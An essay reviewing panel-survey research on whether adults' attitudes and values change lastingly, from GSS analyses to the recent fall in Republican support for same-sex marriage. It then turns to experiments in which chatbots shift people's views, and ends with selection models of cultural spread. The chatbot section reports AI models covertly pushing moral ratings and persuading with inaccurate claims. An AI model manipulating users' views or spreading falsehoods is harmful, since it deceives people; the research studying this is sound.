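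One of the questions Kiley and Vaisey tested is whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. In the General Social Survey's panels, 2,259 people answered it three times, about two years apart, and 257 of them gave a different answer the second time.

1. If all 257 had settled dispositions, one of their first two answers was a lapse, and it was as likely to be the first as the second. About half of them, or 129, should repeat their second answer in the third interview.
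2. In fact 147 did, which is 18 more than expected.

Of the 257 people who gave a new answer, 147 repeated it. Kiley and Vaisey attribute 129 of those repeats to chance and conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of a lasting change. The true number is probably about twice that, because some of the 129 had also changed for good. If L of the 257 people changed for good and all repeated their new answer, while half of the others repeated theirs by chance, then L + (257 − L)/2 = 147, so L is 37, or 1.6% of the sample.

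### What four-year panels show

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes, beliefs and behaviour from 2006 to 2014. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of them (about 40%) and weak evidence on most of the others. The abortion question's φ of 0.62 is higher than the values for three-quarters of the questions. By their method of counting, lasting change affected less than 1% of people on most questions and no more than 5% on any.

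Changes in churchgoing, party membership and gun ownership were among the exceptions. They tended to last, perhaps because external circumstances sustain them, such as new friends at church or a gun in the house. Changes in people's answers also lasted longer when the thing they were asked about had itself changed. The highest φ was for confidence in the executive branch of government, and it came almost entirely from the panel in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews. All six questions on gay rights also showed lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey attribute to the issue's prominence and to the shift among political leaders.

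Age made a consistent difference on only 22 of the 108 questions that showed some lasting change. On most of those, people aged 30 or younger changed more, and on some, such as whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, there was no evidence of lasting change among people over 30. But older people changed more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have no reason to consider until later in life.

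Vaisey and Kiley's *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021) found even less lasting change, using a method that draws on all three answers instead of only predicting the third. They tested the same 183 questions separately in each of the three panels, which gave 536 datasets. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Active updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars. Splitting the data left fewer people in each test, so some small changes probably went undetected.

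These results don't rule out fast change in a society, because lasting change can be rare in any one panel and still add up if it keeps going in one direction. If 1.6% of people change their minds for good every two years, all in the same direction, opinion moves eight points in a decade, more than three times as far as the median American attitude. Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 20 points a decade within generations, which required a net gain of only four people in every hundred every two years.

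Like a correlation between people's first and last answers, φ is unaffected by a shift that moves everyone equally, because α absorbs it. This may partly explain a disagreement about marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey infer from the low φ for that question that new generations drove the rise in support for legalization, whereas The Economist's analysis of the same survey found that people changing their minds contributed more. The two analyses also cover different years.

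### What longer panels show

Four years may be too short to observe changes that come with marriage, parenthood or a new career. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) therefore uses six longer-running panels from Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Australia and the United States. Its model fits a straight line to each person's answers, with its own starting point and slope, rather than comparing how well earlier answers predict later ones. A slope other than zero means the person moved steadily in one direction.

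This model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, or 69%, and the settled dispositions model fitted best for 112. Lersch concludes that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, whereas Kiley and Vaisey had concluded that adults rarely do.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, note that the lasting changes Lersch found averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided, that would equal 3.5 percentage points. Kiley and Vaisey had also found some lasting change on most of their questions. With enough people and enough years, researchers will detect some change on almost anything, so Edelmann and colleagues argue that it is more useful to ask how much people change than whether they do.

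Their answer divides the variation in responses into three parts: stable differences between people, steady change within each person, and fluctuation that comes and goes. Setting the fluctuation aside, they calculate

ω = change within people / (change within people + stable differences between people)

Across 609 items from seven panels, the median ω was 9.4%, and the highest was 26%. The largest ω values were mostly for items like life satisfaction or confidence in particular leaders. Views on gender roles and civil liberties hardly changed. In the American data, people without a college degree changed more than graduates on over 80% of the items, though graduates may differ in other ways that matter, such as age and class.

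A low ω means that adult experience explains little of why people differ from one another, but it does not limit how far they can all move together. ω alone is therefore not enough to infer, as Edelmann and colleagues do, that most cultural change in a society probably comes from new generations. Suppose stable differences between people have a standard deviation of 1, and everyone moves steadily upwards by 0.5 over a panel. With many interviews, the variance of each person's positions around their own midpoint is 0.5²/12, or about 0.02, so ω is 0.02/1.02, or 2%. Yet if the positions follow a bell curve, the share of people above the original average has risen from 50% to 69%.

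### Basic values

Most of the items in these panels measure attitudes. The main research on values in the strict sense uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten basic values, including security, achievement, benevolence and stimulation. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For instance, someone who puts great weight on security tends to put less on stimulation.

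Vecchione and colleagues (2016) followed young adults in Italy for eight years. The average importance of some values rose or fell, but people who held a value more strongly than their peers at the start mostly still did at the end. Bardi and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change*, combined four studies that followed people for three months to two years. When one value became more important to someone, neighbouring values on the circle tended to rise slightly and opposing values to fall. Values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events.

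*How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports that values also shift in predictable ways as people grow older. These shifts don't necessarily change a society's average values. If people care less about excitement as they age, for example, the average stays the same as long as new young people who care more about it keep replacing them.

There is less evidence on basic values than on attitudes, and it comes mostly from ordinary times in rich countries. The finding about life-changing events suggests that disrupting most people's lives at once could change values more than these panels found, but none of them tested this.

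### Regimes that tried to change values

Two German dictatorships disrupted everyone's lives and tried to change what people believed. Because both fell, researchers can check what remained afterwards.

*Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) compares Germans by year of birth, using surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked several questions about Jews. The Nazis taught racial hatred in schools and in the Hitler Youth from 1933 to 1945, so people born in the 1920s and 1930s were the most exposed to it as children. More than fifty years after the regime fell, committed antisemites, who gave extreme answers to a whole set of questions, were two to three times as common in these generations as in the population as a whole. These generations also had more negative views of Jews on average.

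Ageing can't easily explain this, because people born earlier were even older but less antisemitic. However, few of them were still alive to answer, and the survivors may not have been typical. So the same propaganda seems to have had a stronger lasting effect on children than on adults, as the settled dispositions model predicts. It also worked best where antisemitism was already established, as the difference between generations was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

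*Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) examined East Germans' views after communism ended. It used a panel survey that asked people in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for people's financial security, for example when they are ill or unemployed. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after adjustment for income and other economic circumstances. The gap was widest among older people, as older East Germans had lived under communism longest.

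But the gap was closing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would disappear in one to two generations. They attributed about a third of the convergence to older people dying and younger ones coming of age, and the other two-thirds to individuals changing their views. Adults who had spent decades under communism were therefore still adapting, which doesn't fit a strict version of the settled dispositions model. But they were adapting slowly, considering that their laws, currency and employers had changed almost overnight.

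Communism may not explain the whole gap in values between East and West Germans. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) showed that the two regions already differed before the Second World War, and that a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If the people who left were the ones who disliked state control, their departure accounts for some of the gap. This is less of a problem for the evidence of convergence, which concerns changes after 1990.

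### The fall in support for same-sex marriage after 2022

American support for same-sex marriage has declined after a rise that looked like a clear case of people changing their minds for good. The table combines figures from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) and *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) with yearly figures for Republicans from The Dispatch.

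| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal: all adults | 71% | 71% | 69% | 68% | 65% |
| Republicans | 55% | 49% | 46% | 41% | 37% |
| Independents | 73% | – | – | 76% | 67% |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable: all adults | 71% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| Republicans | 56% | 41% | 40% | 38% | 35% |

Among all adults, support for same-sex marriage fell by 0.069 in log-odds a year from 2022, almost exactly as fast as it had risen since 1996. Among Republicans it fell by 0.18 a year. Democrats' support was 87% at both the beginning and the end of that period.

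#### Sampling error

Gallup's May 2026 poll of 1,001 adults had the usual four-point margin of error, according to Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*. Support among all adults fell six points, just above the 5.7-point margin of error for a difference between two such polls. The case for a real decline is strengthened by the fact that support fell in three successive years and moral acceptance fell by nine points.

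If about 300 respondents in each poll were Republicans, the margin of error for a difference between two years is about ten points, well below the 18-point fall. The decline was hard to recognize at first because smaller drops fell within that margin. In 2023, Gallup described Republicans' 49% as statistically similar to recent years, which was reasonable for a six-point drop. But in the same poll, their moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations had dropped 15 points.

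It is less clear whether independents have changed. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux call independents' views largely stable, but support among them fell nine points between 2025 and 2026. Each poll included around 400 independents, so the drop is about the size of the margin of error, and it will take another year or two of polls to find out.

#### People changing party

Metro Weekly (2025) raised the possibility that Republicans hadn't changed their minds about same-sex marriage, and that socially liberal people had stopped calling themselves Republicans. This was hard to rule out in 2025. Since 2022, support had fallen 14 points among Republicans but only three points nationally, and it had risen three points among independents. That is roughly what one would expect if some Republicans who supported same-sex marriage had become independents.

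The 2026 results make this a poor explanation for the whole decline. People who drop a party label keep their opinions, so such moves cannot lower the national figure, which by then was down six points. They should also have raised support among independents, where it had fallen. And the number of people involved would have to be enormous. For support to go from 55% to 37% only because supporters left, x of every 100 Republicans would have to leave, where

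(55 − x) / (100 − x) = 0.37

This gives an x of about 29, which is more than half of all the Republicans who supported same-sex marriage in 2022.

Some people probably did leave the party, and Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in party identification are among the most lasting. But many adults must have started giving a different answer. Generational replacement can't explain the drop either, because young adults are still more supportive than older ones overall, so their arrival should have pushed the figure up.

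#### Party cues

In *Young Republicans are becoming more conservative*, Sides (2026) argues that when opinion changes mainly in one party, the most likely cause is that its supporters are hearing something new from politicians and media figures on their own side. In this case, the fall coincided with a revival of the old claim that gay people "groom" children.

Other surveys show a smaller version of the same trend among Republicans. In the American National Election Studies, Republicans' average warmth towards gay and lesbian people, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 54 in 2020 to 48 in 2024, the first drop in almost thirty years. Their views on gay couples adopting children did not change.

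According to the polling firm Civiqs, opposition to same-sex marriage rose by about 20 points in five years among Republicans aged 18 to 34 and not at all among those 65 and older. Sides suggests that younger people's political attitudes are less firmly set. *Change and Continuity in Attitudes Toward Homosexuality Across the Lifespan* likewise found that attitudes to homosexuality became more stable with age. The age difference also counts against the idea that Republicans are simply returning to views they formed in their youth. Only 22% of Republicans supported same-sex marriage in 2012, and older Republicans have the most hostile views to return to, yet their opposition hasn't risen. Some of the change among the young may come from changes in the group's membership, though, because young people who now choose to be Republicans may be more conservative than those who did so in 2021.

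Party messages do not easily explain the change in attitudes toward marijuana. Republican support for legalizing it fell 13 points between 2024 and 2025, again most steeply among the young, but Sides knows of no matching change in what Republican leaders said. Donald Trump had even backed legalization in Florida. Perhaps young Republicans are adopting a more general conservative identity through social media or friends, and several attitudes along with it.

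#### Changed answers or changed minds

Some Republicans may have disapproved all along and now feel free to say so. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) provides the best evidence that this is not the full explanation. It covers 2.5 million Americans who took online tests between 2021 and 2024. After falling for more than a decade, bias against gay people rose on both the implicit test and the direct question, most of all among conservatives. Across the topics studied, implicit bias began to rise before self-reported bias did. If people had only become more willing to voice old prejudices, that would not explain the rise in implicit bias. The participants were again volunteers.

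Only a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show how many individuals changed their minds, and how many of those people had earlier converted to supporting same-sex marriage. The panel that Lee and Mutz used to study the rise in support ended in 2016. With three interviews, say in 2018, 2022 and 2026, researchers could separate people who supported same-sex marriage only briefly from long-standing supporters who turned against it. Brief support would mean that some of the earlier conversion was shallow, while reversals by long-standing supporters would mean that people can abandon even a view they have held for years.

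### A faster partisan shift

Moral opinion within one political group can shift sharply within a few years. In 2011 and again in October 2016, the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) asked Americans whether an elected official who commits an immoral act in their personal life can still behave ethically and fulfil their duties in public life. The share who said yes rose from 44% to 61% among all adults, and from 30% to 72% among white evangelical Protestants, who went from the religious group least likely to agree to the most likely. Their log-odds of saying yes rose by 0.36 a year, much faster than the 0.22 a year at which weekly Mass attendance fell among Quebec's Catholics in the late 1960s.

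The obvious explanation is Donald Trump, the Republican candidate in 2016, whose private conduct was a major campaign issue. The question names no politician, but many respondents must have had Trump in mind. If so, the question resembles the one about confidence in the executive branch, where answers changed because the person in office changed. White evangelicals may have cared as much about private morality as before but decided that it mattered less than a Supreme Court seat. They may also have adopted whatever principle let them support their own candidate.

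PRRI's two surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, but the explanations make different predictions. If white evangelicals have adopted a new principle, they should apply it equally to a Democrat with a scandalous private life. A pollster could test this by randomly varying the party of the official in the question. A third survey, taken when no candidate's private life was in the news, would show whether white evangelicals still gave the new answer.

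## What conversations with AI do to attitudes and values

Republicans who turned against same-sex marriage may have been following politicians and media figures on their own side. Many people now also discuss personal and political questions with AI chatbots. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments on how far one such conversation shifts people's views. The shift is often ten points or more on a 100-point scale, but most of the shift in political attitudes disappears within months. Nearly all of these experiments measure attitudes or factual beliefs, and the one that comes closest to measuring values is small.

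### Moral judgements after a five-minute chat

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each participant read eight descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating without disclosing that aim. In the other four, the control condition, it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

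| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate shifts were 0.5 points towards leniency and 1.25 towards strictness, or 6% and 16% of the length of the scale. Teng and colleagues report standardized effects (Cohen's d) of 0.7 to 1.6 right after the chats and more than 1 at the follow-up. The ratings at these two points did not differ significantly, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer showed no consistent lasting change.

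The main weakness is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, trying to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. Extreme answers tend to move towards the middle anyway, because some are temporary departures from a person's usual view (regression to the mean). The control average in the table can't show this drift, because high ratings falling and low ratings rising cancel out.

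Teng and colleagues checked for drift by splitting the control ratings at 5. Neither half moved significantly during the five minutes, so the immediate effect is probably real. But by the follow-up, control ratings that started above 5 had also fallen, so part of the apparent persistence is drift. The researchers do not report how much of the two-week change remains after subtracting it. Choosing the direction of each push at random would have avoided the problem.

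The control chats were also about different topics, so five minutes of thinking about the act could have moderated people's ratings even if the chatbot hadn't tried to persuade them. The ratings are also judgements of particular acts, which can change even if the value behind them doesn't. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can quickly change a moral judgement, but weak evidence that it can permanently change a value.

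### Experiments on beliefs, policies and candidates

The first of the larger experiments tested factual beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for about eight minutes, while a control group talked to the model about something else. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues issued a correction that put the number of people in the main analyses at 2,044 and left the main findings unchanged.

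In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with tens of thousands of adults in Britain. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. In a related study in Nature, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for the candidate that voters liked less. They ran the study in three countries, including the United States, where it took place before the 2024 presidential election.

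*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos. In the first experiment, both argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers.

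| Study | Effect right after (points) | Effect later | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024: conspiracy theories | 12.3 and 16.8 in two experiments | No detectable fading after two months | 99% of checked claims true |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: policy | 9.4 on average, 15.9 in the most persuasive set-ups | 36–42% left after a month | 81% of claims accurate, fewer in the most persuasive set-ups |
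| Lin and colleagues, 2025: US candidates | About 2 to 4 | Weaker but still present after a month | Errors even when told to be truthful |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025: tuition | 13 | 5 after five weeks | Not reported |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: policy | 12.9 | 1.9 after 5–10 months | Varied widely between models |

The figures for the voter study come from Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, and the point about the study's errors comes from a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The fact-checker's verdict on the conspiracy study comes from Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

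Most of these points measure how far the average answer moved on a scale from 0 to 100, so a ten-point effect could mean that everyone became slightly more favourable or that a few people changed completely. Only the figure from Chen and colleagues is a change in the share of people who support a policy, the measure that most opinion polls report.

When attitudes move a lot on average, many people can switch sides. In the 2026 policy study, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human belonged to. The AI models moved attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In the study by Chen and colleagues, however, chatbots did only about as well as the videos, perhaps because the chatbots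 used older models and were told to build rapport instead of supplying as many facts as possible.

### Facts, true and false

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the conspiracy experiment, removing one element at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points with GPT-4. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, it lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in the control group. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference, nor did telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A single tailored message, with no conversation, had about 79% of the standard conversation's effect.

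The policy experiments also point to information as the main cause. In the 2025 study, models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than either. Giving the models personal information about the user added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

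The AI models' advantage over humans also seems to come from how much information they supply. The models wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

If these conversations persuade mainly through facts, they probably change attitudes mainly by changing beliefs, to which people then apply the values they already had. A change in values should also shift many judgements at once, but the effects stay close to the topic discussed. Arguing people out of one conspiracy theory lowered their belief in 15 others by only 3 points on average. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that people did not become better at judging claims on their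 own.

The facts an AI model offers need not be true to persuade people. In the 2025 policy study, about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to supply information, compared with 78% otherwise. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 study, true and false claims persuaded people about equally, and people could hardly tell which conversation partners were misleading them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

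### How quickly the effects fade

Three experiments suggest that about 40% of the effect on political attitudes is left after a month, and 14% after five to ten months. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 1% would have been left after five months (0.4⁵ = 0.01). Fading therefore seems to slow down, and a small part of the effect may last. The size of that part is uncertain, since the 2026 study found 1.9 points remaining, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. Most people drifted back towards their earlier views, as one would expect if they had settled dispositions.

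Human persuaders had an even smaller lasting effect, which fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. Changes in behaviour were no more durable than changes in attitudes. People who talked to an AI model gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children than a control group did, and people who talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. When they received a new bonus four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

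Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because little in daily life revives such a belief once someone thinks it is false. Someone who changes their mind about immigration, by contrast, keeps hearing the old arguments from friends, newspapers and their party. None of the experiments here tests this explanation directly.

### Writing help, companions and longer use

Writing tools could influence people without arguing with them, simply by suggesting what to say. The evidence so far is mixed. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave people an AI assistant that suggested messages during heated political conversations. The conversations improved, but policy positions did not change. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased writing assistants did shift users' attitudes on social issues, even when the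 researchers warned users about the bias. The two results are compatible, because Argyle and colleagues designed their assistant to improve the conversation, not to favour a position. Writing assistants may change opinions only when they favour one side.

Research on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, mostly measures wellbeing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier studies of three and five weeks, and one of 981 people in which those who spent more time talking to ChatGPT reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The associations were small, and the study had no group that went without the chatbot. Lonely people may also talk to it more. None of this shows whether months of using a companion chatbot change what someone thinks is right or important.

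The effects of repeated political conversations are just as poorly understood. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend them as a subject for future research, because their follow-up could not show whether later conversations sustain the effect of the first or add to it.

### Why an experimental effect is not a rate of social change

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. The typical conversation in the 2026 policy study lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long arguing with a chatbot about a topic like transport policy. Chen and colleagues tested this by advertising on Meta's platforms, offering people a dollar to talk to their chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two statements.

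The experiments also cover one topic at a time, with nobody arguing the other side, whereas a real campaign has opponents and an audience with other things to think about. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube ad. Their answers varied widely, from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

People may also become more wary of a chatbot once they know it has an agenda. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3, while telling them only that it was an AI made no difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning also reduces persuasion, and *Perceived political bias in large language models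 reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots are less persuasive to people who think they are politically biased.

In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, people who were told the AI's aim still lowered their belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points among people who weren't told. The experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so it doesn't rule out a modest protective effect. Warnings may also matter less in arguments about checkable facts than in arguments about policy.

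#### One effect, two outcomes

Suppose that a conversation with an AI model raises support for a policy by three percentage points, and that 14% of this effect lasts. In one case, a campaign gets 10% of adults to have one such conversation a year, but 40% of the conversations are with its opponents' chatbots, which are equally persuasive in the opposite direction. In another, 60% of adults use AI systems that all lean the same way, and the policy comes up once a month.

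| Step | Rival campaigns | Shared lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right after one conversation | 3 points | 3 points |
| Lasting part (14%) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Averaged over all adults (10% or 60% take part) | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| After opposing conversations (60% minus 40%, or none) | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Over a year (1 or 12 conversations) | 0.008 | 3.0 |

When AI systems lean the same way, opinion moves three percentage points a year, faster than American support for same-sex marriage rose. Starting from 50%, that is about 0.12 in log-odds per year, above the 99th percentile for attitude change in the General Social Survey. The effect almost disappears when there are rival campaigns. The difference comes from how many people talk to the AI, how often they do so and whether opposing influences counter it, not from a more persuasive AI.

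The second result depends on an untested assumption, that the lasting parts of the conversations add up. Suppose instead that nothing lasts, and each conversation loses 60% of its remaining effect every month. The total effect among users, measured just after the latest conversation, then approaches

3 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5 points

If 60% of adults took part, opinion across the population would move three points. This shift would happen once, not every year, and would reverse if people stopped using the systems.

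Three points may also be too high an estimate for an ordinary assistant. The experiments tested deliberate persuasion, and a system that merely favours one side in its choice of facts might have a much smaller effect. Twelve conversations a year on one subject is a lot, too, although a bias across many subjects could shift attitudes on each of them a little.

Chatbots could still realistically shift many people's views in the same direction, because people choose among a limited number of models. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and these conversations can shift their views. The companies that build chatbots can decide which positions their models argue for. So even if every campaign had equal access to the best model, the company that built it could favour one side.

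A long trial could show whether repeated effects add up. Researchers could randomly assign people to assistants with opposite leans for a year, survey them every month, and survey them again a year after they stop using the assistants. Given the figures above, the gap between the two groups would level off at about ten points within a few months if no part of the effect lasts. If the lasting parts add up, the gap would keep growing by about ten points a year, and much of it would remain at the final survey.

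## How copying and competition select values

A company can decide which side its chatbot takes, but values can also shift without anyone deciding that they should. Languages change this way, through what the linguist Rudi Keller, cited in *Technohybridism* (2026), called an invisible-hand process. Each speaker wants only to communicate, but millions of small word choices add up to a different language. Choices about which stories to repeat, whom to imitate and whom to hire can change values in the same way.

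### Three ways for a value to spread

Suppose some families in a town value thrift more than others. If stories about thrifty people are easy to remember, people will repeat them, and some listeners will take up the value. This is *memetic selection*, in which ideas spread because people copy them more often, whether or not they are true or good for the people who hold them. Thrifty families may also grow rich, buy their neighbours' land and attract imitators, which is *competitive selection*. Or the local bank may start lending only to people with savings. Anyone who wants a loan then has to behave thriftily, whatever they think of thrift, and their children grow up with the habit.

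An idea can do well in one of these ways and badly in another. The Shakers, an American religious group that forbade sex, recruited several thousand members in the nineteenth century but had no children to inherit their ideas, and they have since almost died out. A belief can also spread because it helps a whole group. In Conversations with Tyler's *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist argues that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped societies cooperate in larger groups.

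When an institution requires something, behaviour may change long before opinion does. In Ukraine, opinion on gay people's rights hardly changed in the three years after the 2015 ban on workplace discrimination.

### The selection equation

Copying and competition follow the same arithmetic. Let A be the number of people who hold a view and B the number who hold a rival view. If A grows at rate a and B at rate b, the view's advantage is s = a − b. If x is the share of people who hold the view, its log-odds are

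ln(x/(1−x)) = ln(A/B) = ln A − ln B

Since ln A rises by a per unit of time and ln B by b, the log-odds rise by s. Written for the share itself, the same result is

dx/dt = s·x(1−x)

Growth again follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow at first because there are few people to copy, and slow near the end because few people are left to adopt the value.

Small advantages add up quickly. Suppose that a view has a 2% copying advantage in each monthly round.

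1. In a town of 1,000 people, 500 hold the view and 500 hold its rival. After a month the odds have risen from 1 to 1.02, so about 505 hold the view and 495 hold the rival.
2. In log-odds, that is a rise of ln(1.02) = 0.0198.
3. Twelve such months give 0.24 a year.

This is roughly as fast as Quebec's Catholics stopped going to weekly Mass in the late 1960s (0.22 a year), but hardly anyone in the town would notice five people changing their minds.

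If the advantage per round is k and there are n rounds a year, the yearly rate is n × ln(1 + k), or roughly n × k when k is small. Doubling the number of rounds therefore has almost the same effect as doubling the advantage. The table shows this for a view that starts at 10%.

| Advantage | Log-odds per year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% a year | 0.02 | 11% | 12% |
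| 2% a month | 0.24 | 18% | 54% |
| 4% a month | 0.47 | 31% | 92% |
| 2% every half-month | 0.48 | 32% | 93% |
| 2% a week | 1.03 | 71% | over 99% |

### When the equation fails

The example assumes that everyone reconsiders the matter every month. If only one person in twenty does, the rate falls from 0.24 to 0.012 a year, which is slower than the average attitude changes in the General Social Survey. Panel surveys suggest that most adults rarely change their minds for good, so most values probably go through few rounds of real reconsideration, however often people hear about the subject.

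The advantage may also depend on how common the view already is. If people copy the majority, a view loses followers while it is rare and gains them once it is common. A single value of s cannot describe this, and the threshold models describe it better.

Chance matters when few people hold a view. Under the standard assumptions of population genetics, a new variant with one carrier and a 2% advantage dies out about 96% of the time. The equation describes what happens to the few variants that survive.

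*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) raises the more basic objection that selection models treat people as passive imitators of ready-made units of culture, when people actually transform ideas by thinking them through. This is a serious problem for a complicated idea like a political philosophy. It matters less for survey answers such as "agree" and "disagree", because researchers can apply the equation to the number of people who give each answer without assuming that they all reached it in the same way.

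For the same reason, a good fit between the equation and a survey trend explains very little. Researchers can calculate a value of s for any view whose log-odds rise steadily, including support for same-sex marriage, which grew partly because people got to know gay friends and relatives. To show that selection caused a change, researchers need evidence of what people were exposed to and what they then adopted.

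### Television in India and Brazil

The spread of television provides some of this evidence, because programmes reached some places years before others. Broadcasters compete for viewers, so they show what people enjoy. If popular dramas are about city women with jobs and few children, people who watch for the story also see that way of life. Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

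In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2007) used a survey of women in 180 Indian communities, 35 in Delhi and the rest rural, conducted in 2001, 2002 and 2003. Cable television arrived in 21 of the communities during those years. The most popular cable programmes included soap operas about rich urban families, in which women were more independent than most of the viewers. Jensen and Oster compared how each woman's answers changed in places that got cable and places that didn't.

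After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say in household decisions. Depending on the measure, 45% to 70% of the gap between rural and urban areas disappeared within two years. The average village had had cable for only six or seven months when interviewers returned. Earlier changes in attitudes did not predict which villages would get cable, which makes it less likely that those villages were already becoming more liberal.

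Jensen and Oster point out that television may have taught women what an interviewer wants to hear. They also found that more girls went to school and women had fewer babies, and these changes are harder to misreport than attitudes.

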